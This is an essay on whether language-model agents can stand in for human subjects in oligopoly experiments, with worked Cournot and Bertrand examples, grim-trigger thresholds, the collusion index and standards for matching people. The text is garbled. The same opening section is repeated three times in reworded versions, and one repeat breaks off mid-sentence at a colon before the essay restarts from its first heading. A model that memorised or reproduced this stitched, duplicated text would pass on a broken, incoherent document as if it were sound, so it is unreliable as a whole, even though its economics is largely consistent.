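# Can Language Model Agents Stand In for Human Subjects in Oligopoly Experiments?

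## The games, the benchmarks and what standing in would require

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, each large enough that its decisions change what the others earn. Examples include airlines on a single route and cement makers in one region. Each seller must guess what two or three known competitors will do while they make the same guess about it. A monopolist has no rivals and a wheat farmer can take the market price as given, so neither faces this problem. Economists have studied it with game theory and, for more than sixty years, with laboratory experiments in which they pay people to run imaginary firms. Engel (2007) counted some 150 papers on such experiments in *How Much Collusion?*.

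Since 2023, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of human subjects in oligopoly experiments. An LLM agent receives the state of the game as text, usually with notes it wrote in the previous round, and returns a price, a quantity, or a choice between cooperating and not. Such agents are cheap and fast, which makes them a tempting substitute for paid subjects. Judging whether they can replace people requires some game theory, because the interesting markets are those where many outcomes are consistent with theory and only data can show which of them people reach.

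### A market worked through

The field still relies on two nineteenth-century models. In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities, and total output determines the price. In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much to buy.

Suppose two firms sell an identical good in a Cournot market, the price equals 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. (This is the market in which Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, found some collusion between two human players and none among four or five.) If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1 earns

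(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 1) × q₁ = (99 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

For any given q₂, this profit peaks at q₁ = (99 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's condition is the same with q₁ and q₂ swapped, and both conditions hold only when each firm makes 33 units. Total output is then 66, the price is 34, and each firm earns 33 × 33 = 1,089. This is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, meaning that if the game were played once, neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantity.

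A single owner of both firms would earn more. Joint profit is (99 − Q) × Q, where Q is total output, and it peaks at Q = 49.5. The price then rises to 50.5 and joint profit to 2,450, with each firm making 24.75 units and earning 1,225. If the firms instead expand until the price equals the unit cost, they make 99 units in total and earn no profit.

| Outcome | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
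|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 49.5 | 50.5 | 1,225 |
| Nash equilibrium (one-shot) | 66 | 34 | 1,089 |
| Price equal to cost | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The Nash price depends on the rules of the market as well as its customers. If the same two firms set prices instead, either can undercut a rival's price above 1 by a cent and take every buyer. The only equilibrium is then a price equal to cost, so the Nash price falls from 34 to 1 even though demand and costs are unchanged. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets this out as its base case. Most price-setting experiments with LLM agents soften this effect by making the products differ a little, so that a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. In the market used in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where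 the unit cost is 1, the Nash price works out at about 1.47 and the joint monopoly price at about 1.92.

### How repetition can hold the price up

Two Cournot firms that meet only once cannot sustain an output of 24.75 units each. If firm 2 makes 24.75, firm 1's most profitable reply is (99 − 24.75)/2 = 37.125 units. The price then drops to about 38, firm 1 earns 1,378 instead of 1,225, and firm 2 earns only 919. Each firm can calculate both its own gain from producing more and its rival's.

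Repetition changes the firms' incentives because a rival can respond in the next round. If each firm expects that cutting its price or expanding its output would provoke retaliation that costs it more than it gains, both may hold back without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which firms communicate to arrange their prices.

In the laboratory, experimenters make future rounds matter by continuing the game after each round with probability δ, called the continuation probability, and otherwise ending it. Roth and Murnighan first used this method in 1978, according to *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016). A player who cares about expected earnings weights the next round by δ, the one after it by δ², and so on, just as an investor discounts later profits.

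The simplest strategy that can sustain the monopoly output is grim trigger. A firm following it makes 24.75 units as long as both firms have always done so, and after any departure makes 33 units in every later round. Against a rival who plays this way, a firm that keeps to 24.75 expects

1,225 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1,225 / (1 − δ),

while a firm that deviates now expects one good round and Nash profits ever after:

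1,378 + 1,089 × δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (1,378 − 1,225) / (1,378 − 1,089) = 153/289 = 9/17,

or about 0.53. With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth about 12,250 and deviation about 11,180. With δ = 0.4 the order flips, to 2,042 against 2,104. The threat is also believable, since 33 units each is itself a Nash equilibrium and neither firm gains by abandoning the punishment on its own.

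The two-firm Cournot threshold of 9/17 is low, since a game with that continuation probability lasts on average 17/8 rounds, a little over two. For Bertrand firms with identical goods, the threshold is 1/2 with two firms and 1 − 1/n with n, so a third firm raises it to 2/3. The two-firm figures are close by something of a coincidence, because the incentives behind them differ. A Bertrand firm that undercuts doubles its profit for one round and then earns nothing, whereas a Cournot firm that deviates gains an eighth for one round and afterwards still makes 89% of the collusive profit. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the weaker temptation under Cournot makes collusion easier while the weaker punishment makes it harder, and they decline to rank the two kinds of market by ease of collusion.

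In theory, a known last round rules out cooperation throughout the game. Suppose both firms know that the game has exactly 25 rounds. In round 25 there is no future cooperation to protect, so each produces 33 units whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 24, so they have no reason to limit output then either. The same reasoning applies to round 23 and so on back to the start. The argument requires each firm to trust the other to follow it all the way, and people do not reliably do so. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation at the end as a hallmark of such games, which implies that some cooperation had lasted until then. In experiments with LLM agents, stating the number of rounds in the instructions therefore changes the game, and a comparison with people is fair only if they were also told the number.

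With an uncertain end and δ above the threshold, theory allows collusion but doesn't predict it. Both firms playing grim trigger is an equilibrium, but so is both producing 33 units in every round, and there are many others in between. An LLM agent that settles at 24.75 units and another that settles at 33 may both be playing equilibrium strategies, so we can't tell from the theory which one behaves like a person.

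### The same problem with two actions

Much of the evidence on repetition comes from a smaller game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. It has four payoffs: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. The Cournot market becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the firms can choose only 24.75 units ("cooperate") or 33 units ("defect"). The payoffs are then T = 1,361, R = 1,225, P = 1,089 and S = 1,021.

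Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale such games to compare them. The temptation to defect becomes g = (T − R)/(R − P), and grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least g/(1 + g). Here g equals 1, so the threshold is 1/2. This is slightly below 9/17 because a firm limited to two quantities cannot choose the best deviation, 37.125. Replacing T with the payoff from that deviation gives g = 9/8 and restores the threshold of 9/17. Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection of human experiments includes a game with exactly these proportions, which 114 subjects played at a continuation probability of 0.75.

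The prisoner's dilemma is simpler, but its two actions leave no room for partial collusion. Two firms can produce 60 units in total, a little below the Nash level, while two prisoners can do something similar only by alternating between actions.

### The collusion index

A price of 40 means one thing in the market above and something else in a market with other costs, so researchers convert outcomes to a common scale. The collusion index places the one-shot Nash equilibrium at 0 and joint monopoly at 1:

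- for prices, (observed price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price);
- for quantities, (Nash output − observed output) / (Nash output − monopoly output).

In the Cournot example, a total output of 60 scores (66 − 60)/(66 − 49.5) = 0.36, and the price version gives the same score because demand is linear. An output of 99, where price equals cost, scores −2. In the differentiated Bertrand market of Fish and colleagues, a price of 1.70 scores about one half.

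The index can be misread in two ways. First, an index computed from profits is higher than one computed from prices, because the first moves from Nash toward monopoly bring most of the profit gain. At 60 units, the profit index is 0.60. Second, some authors measure from the outcome where price equals cost instead of from Nash, and Engel reported results both ways. The Nash output of 66 already scores 0.67 on the price-equals-cost scale, so a reader who confuses the two scales could mistake ordinary Cournot competition for a cartel. Index values here are measured from Nash to monopoly unless stated otherwise.

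The index also measures only a market's final outcome, not how the players reached it. Two confused players who each happen to produce 24.75 units score a perfect 1. Whether anything sustains that outcome depends on what each player would do if the other increased output.

### Three standards for a stand-in

LLM agents could match human subjects in three ways, each more demanding than the last. A level match is agreement on an average, such as a price or a cooperation rate. A treatment-effect match is agreement on how a new condition affects behavior, in both direction and size, for example when a firm enters, the game gets longer or the players may talk. Most experiments are run to measure such effects. A match in individuals means that the agents differ from one another about as much as people do and respond to a rival's moves in similar ways.

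An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Many pairs of players compete in the two-firm Cournot market, some with a continuation probability of 0.9 and some with 0.3.

| Players (invented data) | Average total output, δ = 0.9 | Average total output, δ = 0.3 | Individual pairs at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 66 | half at 50, half at 70 |
| Model A | 60 | 60 | all near 60 |
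| Model B | 54 | 60 | half at 44, half at 64 |
| Model C | 60 | 66 | all near 60 |

A researcher who ran only the longer game would judge Model A a success, and would then conclude from it that the length of the game makes no difference. Model B gets the effect of length right, even though it gets every average wrong. A model that matched the human average in every treatment would also match the effect, but researchers are most tempted to simulate when they lack human data for one of the treatments. Model C gets every average right, but all its pairs have an index of 0.36, whereas half of the human pairs are almost at monopoly, with an index of 0.97, and the other half compete harder than Nash. A competition authority that used Model C to predict how many markets would end up near the monopoly price would conclude that none would, even though half of the human pairs did.

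Strategies can be even harder to detect than spread. A pair of agents that always produce 24.75 units and a pair that play grim trigger have identical records until an agent raises its output, so a researcher who never makes a rival do so cannot tell the pairs apart.

Real data also show that realistic answers don't imply accurate effects. The largest test comes from outside economics. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three LLMs simulate 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment on messages about climate change. The models' average error on individual answers was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. On the effects of the messages, their error was about twice that of the regressions, roughly 9 points against 4. Across countries, the two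 kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that made the simulated answers most realistic, the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine cases. The models were small (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and a questionnaire is not a market, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over. But I think the warning about method applies to any field where researchers tune a prompt against a baseline and then use it to forecast a change.

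## The games, the benchmarks and what standing in would require

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, each large enough that its decisions change what the others earn. Airlines on a single route and cement makers in one region are examples. An oligopolist must guess what two or three known competitors will do while they make the same guess about it. A wheat farmer, who can take the market price as given, and a monopolist, who has no rivals, don't face this problem. Economists have studied it with game theory and, for more than sixty years, with laboratory experiments in which they pay people to run imaginary firms. Engel (2007), in *How Much Collusion?*, counted some 150 papers on such experiments.

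Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games. An LLM agent receives the state of the game as text, usually with notes it wrote in the previous round, and returns a price, a quantity, or a choice of whether to cooperate. Such agents are cheap and fast, which makes them an attractive substitute for paid subjects. Judging whether they can replace people requires some game theory, because in the interesting markets theory allows many outcomes and only data can show which of them people reach.

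### A market worked through

Oligopoly experiments still rely mainly on two nineteenth-century models. In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities, and total output determines the price. In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices, and buyers respond.

Suppose two firms sell an identical good in a Cournot market, the price equals 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. (This is the market in which Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, found some collusion between two human players and none among four or five.) If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1 earns

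(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 1) × q₁ = (99 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

For any given q₂, this profit peaks at q₁ = (99 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's profit likewise peaks at q₂ = (99 − q₁)/2, and both conditions hold only when each firm makes 33 units. Total output is then 66, the price is 34, and each firm earns 33 × 33 = 1,089. If the game is played once, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantity, so this is the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

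A single owner of both firms would earn more. Joint profit is (99 − Q) × Q, where Q is total output, and it peaks at Q = 49.5. The price then rises to 50.5 and joint profit to 2,450. If the firms split output equally, each makes 24.75 units and earns 1,225. If they instead expand until the price equals the unit cost, they make 99 units in total and earn nothing.

| Outcome | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
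|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 49.5 | 50.5 | 1,225 |
| Nash equilibrium (one-shot) | 66 | 34 | 1,089 |
| Price equal to cost | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium price depends on the rules of the market as well as on demand. If the same two firms set prices instead, either can undercut a rival's price above 1 by a cent and take every buyer. The Nash price therefore falls from 34 to 1, which equals unit cost, even though demand and costs are unchanged. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, written for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), uses this kind of price competition as its base case. Experimenters often make the products slightly different, so that a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. In the market used in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where unit cost is 1, the Nash price is about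 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is about 1.92.

### How repetition can hold the price up

When two Cournot firms play only once, producing 24.75 units each is not an equilibrium. If firm 2 produces 24.75, firm 1's most profitable output is (99 − 24.75)/2 = 37.125 units. The price then falls to about 38, firm 1 earns 1,378 instead of 1,225, and firm 2 earns only 919. Both firms can work out that each has this incentive to produce more.

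Repeating the game changes each firm's incentives, because its rival can respond in the next round. If each firm expects that expanding output or cutting its price would provoke retaliation that costs it more than the move gains, both may hold back without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, as distinct from explicit collusion, in which firms communicate to arrange their prices.

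To make future rounds matter to players in the laboratory, experimenters continue the game after each round with probability δ, called the continuation probability, and otherwise end it. According to *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), Roth and Murnighan first used this method in 1978. A player who cares about expected earnings weights the next round by δ, the one after it by δ², and so on, just as an investor discounts later profits.

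The simplest strategy that can sustain the monopoly output is grim trigger. A firm following it makes 24.75 units as long as both firms have always done so, and after any departure makes 33 units in every later round. Against a rival who plays this way, a firm that keeps to 24.75 expects

1,225 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1,225 / (1 − δ),

while a firm that deviates now expects one good round and Nash profits ever after:

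1,378 + 1,089 × δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (1,378 − 1,225) / (1,378 − 1,089) = 153/289 = 9/17,

or about 0.53. With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth about 12,250 and deviation about 11,180. With δ = 0.4 the order flips, to 2,042 against 2,104. The threat is also believable, since 33 units each is itself a Nash equilibrium and neither firm gains by abandoning the punishment on its own.

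The required continuation probability is lower than one might expect. At 9/17, the threshold for two Cournot firms, a game lasts 17/8 rounds on average, a little over two. For Bertrand firms with identical goods, the threshold is 1 − 1/n with n firms, which gives 1/2 for two firms and 2/3 for three. The closeness of the two-firm thresholds is something of a coincidence. A Bertrand firm that undercuts doubles its profit for one round and then earns nothing, whereas a Cournot firm that deviates gains an eighth for one round and afterwards still makes 89% of the collusive profit. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the weaker temptation under Cournot makes collusion easier while the weaker punishment makes it harder, and they decline to rank the two kinds of market by how easily firms collude.

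In theory, firms cannot sustain cooperation when they know which round is the last. Suppose both firms know that the game has exactly 25 rounds. In round 25 there is no future to protect, so each produces 33 units whatever happened before. Both can foresee this in round 24, so neither expects round 25 to bring a reward for restraint or a punishment for expansion. The same reasoning applies to round 23 and so on back to the start. This argument requires each firm to trust the other to follow the reasoning all the way, and people do not reliably do so. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation at the end as a hallmark of such games, which implies that some cooperation lasted until then. In experiments with LLM agents, stating the number of rounds in the instructions therefore changes the game, and a comparison with people is fair only if they were told the same thing.

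When the game's end is uncertain and δ is above the threshold, theory permits collusion but does not predict it. It is an equilibrium for both firms to play grim trigger, for both to produce 33 units in every round, or for them to follow one of many arrangements in between. An LLM agent that settles at 24.75 units and another that settles at 33 may therefore both be playing equilibrium strategies, and the theory does not show which of them resembles a person.

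### The same problem with two actions

Much of the evidence on repetition comes from a smaller game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses only whether to cooperate or defect. It has four payoffs: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. The Cournot market becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the firms can choose only 24.75 units (cooperate) or 33 units (defect). The payoffs are then T = 1,361, R = 1,225, P = 1,089 and S = 1,021.

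Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale such games to make them comparable. The temptation to defect becomes g = (T − R)/(R − P), and grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least g/(1 + g). Here g equals 1, so the threshold is 1/2. This is slightly below 9/17 because a firm limited to two quantities cannot choose the ideal deviation of 37.125. Replacing T with that deviation's payoff gives g = 9/8 and a threshold of 9/17. The experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette assembled include one whose payoffs have exactly the same proportions as the reduced game's, in which 114 subjects played at a continuation probability of 0.75.

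With only two actions, the prisoner's dilemma leaves little room for partial collusion. Two firms can produce 60 units between them, a little below the Nash output, but two prisoners can only approximate that by mixing or alternating their choices over time.

### The collusion index

A price of 40 means one thing in the market above and something else in a market with other costs, so researchers convert outcomes to a common scale. The collusion index places the one-shot Nash equilibrium at 0 and joint monopoly at 1:

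- for prices, (observed price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price);
- for quantities, (Nash output − observed output) / (Nash output − monopoly output).

In the Cournot example, a total output of 60 gives (66 − 60)/(66 − 49.5) = 0.36, and using prices instead of output gives the same number because demand is linear. An output of 99, where price equals cost, gives −2. In the differentiated Bertrand market of Fish and colleagues, a price of 1.70 gives about 0.5.

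The index is easy to misread because it can be computed in different ways. An index based on profits is higher than one based on prices, since the first steps away from Nash bring most of the gain in profit. At 60 units, the profit version is 0.60. Some authors also measure from the outcome where price equals cost instead of from Nash, and Engel expressed results both ways. Measured from price equal to cost, the Nash output of 66 scores 0.67, so a reader who confuses the two scales could mistake ordinary Cournot competition for a cartel.

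The index measures only a market's outcome, not how the players reached it. Two confused players who each happen to produce 24.75 units score a perfect 1. Whether anything sustains that outcome depends on how each player would respond if the other produced more.

### Three standards for a stand-in

The loosest standard for LLM agents is a level match, which means that they agree with people on an average, such as a price or a cooperation rate. Most experiments, however, test what happens when something changes, such as when a firm enters, the game gets longer or the players are allowed to talk. A treatment-effect match means that agents and people agree on the direction and size of the effect. A match in individuals is more demanding still, because it requires the agents to differ from one another about as much as people do and to respond to a rival's moves in similar ways.

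This example uses invented numbers to show how these can differ. Many pairs of players play in the two-firm Cournot market, some with a continuation probability of 0.9 and some with 0.3.

| Players (invented data) | Average total output, δ = 0.9 | Average total output, δ = 0.3 | Individual pairs at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 66 | half at 50, half at 70 |
| Model A | 60 | 60 | all near 60 |
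| Model B | 54 | 60 | half at 44, half at 64 |
| Model C | 60 | 66 | all near 60 |

A researcher who had human data only for the longer game would declare Model A a success and conclude from it that the length of the game makes no difference. Model B misses both averages but reproduces the effect of length. Matching the human average in every treatment would guarantee matching the effect, but researchers are most tempted to use a simulation when they lack human data for one of the treatments. Model C matches both averages, yet every Model C pair has an index near 0.36, while half of the human pairs are almost at monopoly, with an index of 0.97, and the other half compete harder than Nash. A competition authority that used Model C to estimate how many markets would end up near the monopoly price would therefore predict none, although half of the human pairs did.

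Differences in strategy can be even harder to detect than differences in spread. A pair of agents that always produce 24.75 units and a pair that play grim trigger leave identical records until someone expands output, so a researcher who never makes a rival expand cannot tell the two pairs apart.

Real data also show that LLMs can simulate individual answers fairly well and still estimate treatment effects poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three LLMs simulate 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' average error in individual answers was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions. Their error in the effects of the interventions was about twice that of the regressions, roughly 9 points against 4. Across countries,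 the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that made the simulated answers most realistic, the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine cases. The models were small (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and the participants answered a questionnaire rather than competing in a market, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to oligopoly experiments. The warning in the paper's title still applies wherever researchers tune a prompt against a baseline and then use it to forecast a change.

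Two groups of people can also respond similarly to a treatment while cooperating at very different levels. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from newer experiments that inexperienced subjects facing the same payoffs would go from 49% to 62%. The levels may differ because the older subjects played against a computer program and competed for a single prize. An LLM agent that misses a human average by twenty points may therefore be no further from it than another human sample would be, which is a good reason to put more weight on treatment effects than on levels.

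Effects have their own pitfall, which is that an agent may respond to things that leave people cold. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* makes the underlying point in general terms:

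## The games, the benchmarks and what standing in would require

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, each large enough that its decisions change what the others earn, such as the airlines on a single route or the cement makers in one region. Each seller must guess what its few known competitors will do while they make the same guess about it. A wheat farmer doesn't face this problem because he can take the market price as given, and a monopolist doesn't because it has no rivals. Economists have studied oligopoly with game theory and, for more than sixty years, with laboratory experiments in which they pay people to run imaginary firms. Engel (2007), in *How Much Collusion?*, counted about 150 papers on such experiments.

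Since 2023 researchers have run oligopoly experiments with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the role of human subjects. An LLM agent receives the state of the game as text, usually with notes it wrote in the previous round, and returns a price, a quantity, or a choice of whether to cooperate. Such agents are cheap and fast, which makes them tempting substitutes for paid subjects. Judging whether they can replace people requires some game theory, because in the interesting markets theory allows many outcomes and only data can show which of them people reach.

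### A market worked through

Research on oligopoly still relies on two nineteenth-century models. In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities and total output determines the price, while in a Bertrand market, firms choose prices and buyers decide how much to buy from each.

Suppose two firms sell an identical good in a Cournot market, the price equals 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. (This is the market in which Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, found some collusion between two human players and none among four or five.) If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1 earns

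(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 1) × q₁ = (99 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

For any given q₂, this profit is highest at q₁ = (99 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best quantity is likewise q₂ = (99 − q₁)/2, and both conditions hold only when each firm makes 33 units. Total output is then 66, the price is 34, and each firm earns 33 × 33 = 1,089. This is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, because neither firm could earn more in a single play of the game by changing only its own quantity.

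A single owner of both firms would earn more. Joint profit is (99 − Q) × Q, where Q is total output, and it peaks at Q = 49.5. The price then rises to 50.5 and joint profit to 2,450, so each firm makes 24.75 units and earns 1,225. If the firms instead expand output until the price equals the unit cost, they make 99 units in total and earn no profit.

| Outcome | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
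|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly | 49.5 | 50.5 | 1,225 |
| Nash equilibrium (one-shot) | 66 | 34 | 1,089 |
| Price equal to cost | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The rules of the market matter as much as its customers. If the same two firms set prices instead of quantities, a firm that charges more than 1 gives its rival a reason to charge a cent less and take every buyer. The equilibrium price then equals cost, which is the base case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, written by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) for the European Commission. The Nash price falls from 34 to 1, although demand and costs are unchanged. Experimenters often soften this effect by making the products slightly different, so that a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. In the market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave their agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the unit cost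 is 1, the Nash price is about 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is about 1.92.

### How repetition can hold the price up

When two Cournot firms meet only once, producing 24.75 units each is not an equilibrium. If firm 2 makes 24.75 units, firm 1's most profitable reply is (99 − 24.75)/2 = 37.125 units. The price then drops to about 38, firm 1 earns 1,378 instead of 1,225, and firm 2 earns only 919. Each firm can make this calculation for itself and for its rival.

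Repetition changes the firms' incentives because a rival can respond in the next round. If each firm expects to lose more profit from retaliation than it would gain by expanding output or cutting its price, both may hold back without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, as distinct from explicit collusion, in which firms communicate to arrange their prices.

In the laboratory, experimenters make future rounds matter by continuing the game after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise ending it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) report in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that Roth and Murnighan first used this method in 1978. A player who cares about expected earnings weights the next round by δ, the one after it by δ², and so on, just as an investor discounts later profits.

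The simplest strategy that can sustain the monopoly output is grim trigger. A firm following it makes 24.75 units as long as both firms have always done so, and after any departure makes 33 units in every later round. Against a rival who plays this way, a firm that keeps to 24.75 expects

1,225 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1,225 / (1 − δ),

while a firm that deviates now expects one good round and Nash profits ever after:

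1,378 + 1,089 × δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (1,378 − 1,225) / (1,378 − 1,089) = 153/289 = 9/17,

or about 0.53. With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth about 12,250 and deviation about 11,180. With δ = 0.4 the order flips, to 2,042 against 2,104. The threat is also believable, since 33 units each is itself a Nash equilibrium and neither firm gains by abandoning the punishment on its own.

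The threshold of 9/17 for two Cournot firms is lower than one might expect, since a game with that continuation probability lasts on average only 17/8 rounds, a little over two. For Bertrand firms with identical goods, the threshold is 1/2 with two firms and 1 − 1/n with n, so a third firm raises it to 2/3. The similarity of the two-firm thresholds is something of a coincidence, because the incentives differ. A Bertrand firm that undercuts doubles its profit for one round and then earns nothing, whereas a Cournot firm that deviates gains an eighth and afterwards still makes 89% of the collusive profit. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the weaker temptation in Cournot markets makes collusion easier while the weaker punishment makes it harder, and they decline to rank the two kinds of market by how easily firms collude.

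In theory, a known last round removes the reason to cooperate. Suppose both firms know that the game has exactly 25 rounds. In round 25 there is no future to protect, so each produces 33 units whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 24, so neither expects its output in that round to affect what the other does in round 25. The same reasoning applies to round 23 and so on back to the start. This argument requires each firm to trust the other to follow it all the way, and people do not reliably do so. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation at the end as a hallmark of such games, which implies that some cooperation lasted until then. In experiments with LLM agents, stating the number of rounds in the instructions therefore changes the game, and a comparison with people is fair only if they were told the same thing.

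With an uncertain end and δ above the threshold, theory allows collusion but doesn't predict it. Both firms playing grim trigger is an equilibrium, but so is both firms making 33 units forever, and so are many arrangements in between. An LLM agent that settles at 24.75 units and another that settles at 33 may both be playing good strategies, and the theory doesn't show which of them resembles a person.

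### The same problem with two actions

Much of the evidence on repetition comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a smaller game in which each player can only cooperate or defect. A player earns T for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. The Cournot market becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the firms can choose only between 24.75 units ("cooperate") and 33 units ("defect"). The payoffs are then T = 1,361, R = 1,225, P = 1,089 and S = 1,021.

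Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale such games to compare them, measuring the temptation to defect as g = (T − R)/(R − P). Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least g/(1 + g). Here g equals 1, so the threshold is 1/2. This is slightly below 9/17 because a firm limited to two quantities cannot choose the most profitable deviation, 37.125. Using that deviation's payoff as T gives g = 9/8 and a threshold of 9/17. In one of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette assembled, 114 people played a game with exactly the same payoff proportions as the reduced game, at a continuation probability of 0.75.

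With only two actions, the prisoner's dilemma leaves little room for partial collusion. Two firms can produce a total of 60 units, a little below the Nash equilibrium, but two players in the prisoner's dilemma can only approximate that by varying their choices over time.

### The collusion index

A price of 40 means one thing in the market above and something else in a market with other costs, so researchers convert outcomes to a common scale. The collusion index places the one-shot Nash equilibrium at 0 and joint monopoly at 1:

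- for prices, (observed price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price);
- for quantities, (Nash output − observed output) / (Nash output − monopoly output).

In the Cournot example, a total output of 60 gives (66 − 60)/(66 − 49.5) = 0.36. Using prices instead of quantities gives the same result because the demand curve is a straight line. An output of 99, where price equals cost, gives −2. In the differentiated Bertrand market of Fish and colleagues, a price of 1.70 gives about one half.

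The index is easy to misread because its value depends on how it is computed. An index based on profits is higher than one based on prices, since the first output cuts below the Nash level bring most of the profit gain. At 60 units, the profit-based index is 0.60. Some authors also measure from the outcome where price equals cost instead of from Nash, and Engel expressed results both ways. Measured from price equal to cost, the Nash output of 66 scores 0.67, so a reader who confuses the two scales could mistake ordinary Cournot competition for a cartel.

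The index measures the outcome a market reached, not how it got there. Two confused players who each happen to make 24.75 units score a perfect 1. Whether the players' strategies sustain that outcome depends on how each would respond if the other increased output.

### Three standards for a stand-in

The loosest standard for LLM agents is a level match, which means that they agree with people on an average, such as a price or a cooperation rate. Most experiments, however, test what happens when something changes, such as when a firm enters, the game gets longer or the players may talk. A treatment-effect match means that agents and people agree on the direction and size of the effect of such a change. A match in individuals is more demanding still. It requires the agents to differ from one another about as much as people do and to respond to a rival's moves in similar ways.

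These can differ, as in an invented example where many pairs of players play in the two-firm Cournot market, some with a continuation probability of 0.9 and some with 0.3.

| Players (invented data) | Average total output, δ = 0.9 | Average total output, δ = 0.3 | Individual pairs at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 66 | half at 50, half at 70 |
| Model A | 60 | 60 | all near 60 |
| Model B | 54 | 60 | half at 44, half at 64 |
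| Model C | 60 | 66 | all near 60 |

A researcher who had human data only for the longer game would judge Model A a success and then conclude from it that the length of the game makes no difference. Model B gets the effect of length right despite missing both averages. A model that matched the human average in every treatment would also match the effect, but researchers are most tempted to use a simulation when they lack human data for one of the treatments. Model C matches both averages but not the distribution behind them. Half of the human pairs are almost at monopoly, with an index of 0.97, and the other half compete harder than Nash, while every Model C pair is near 0.36. A competition authority estimating how many markets would end up near the monopoly price would therefore get half from the human data and none from Model C.

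Strategies can be even harder to detect than spread. A pair of agents that produce 24.75 units whatever happens and a pair that play grim trigger leave identical records until someone raises output, so a researcher has to make a rival raise output to tell them apart.

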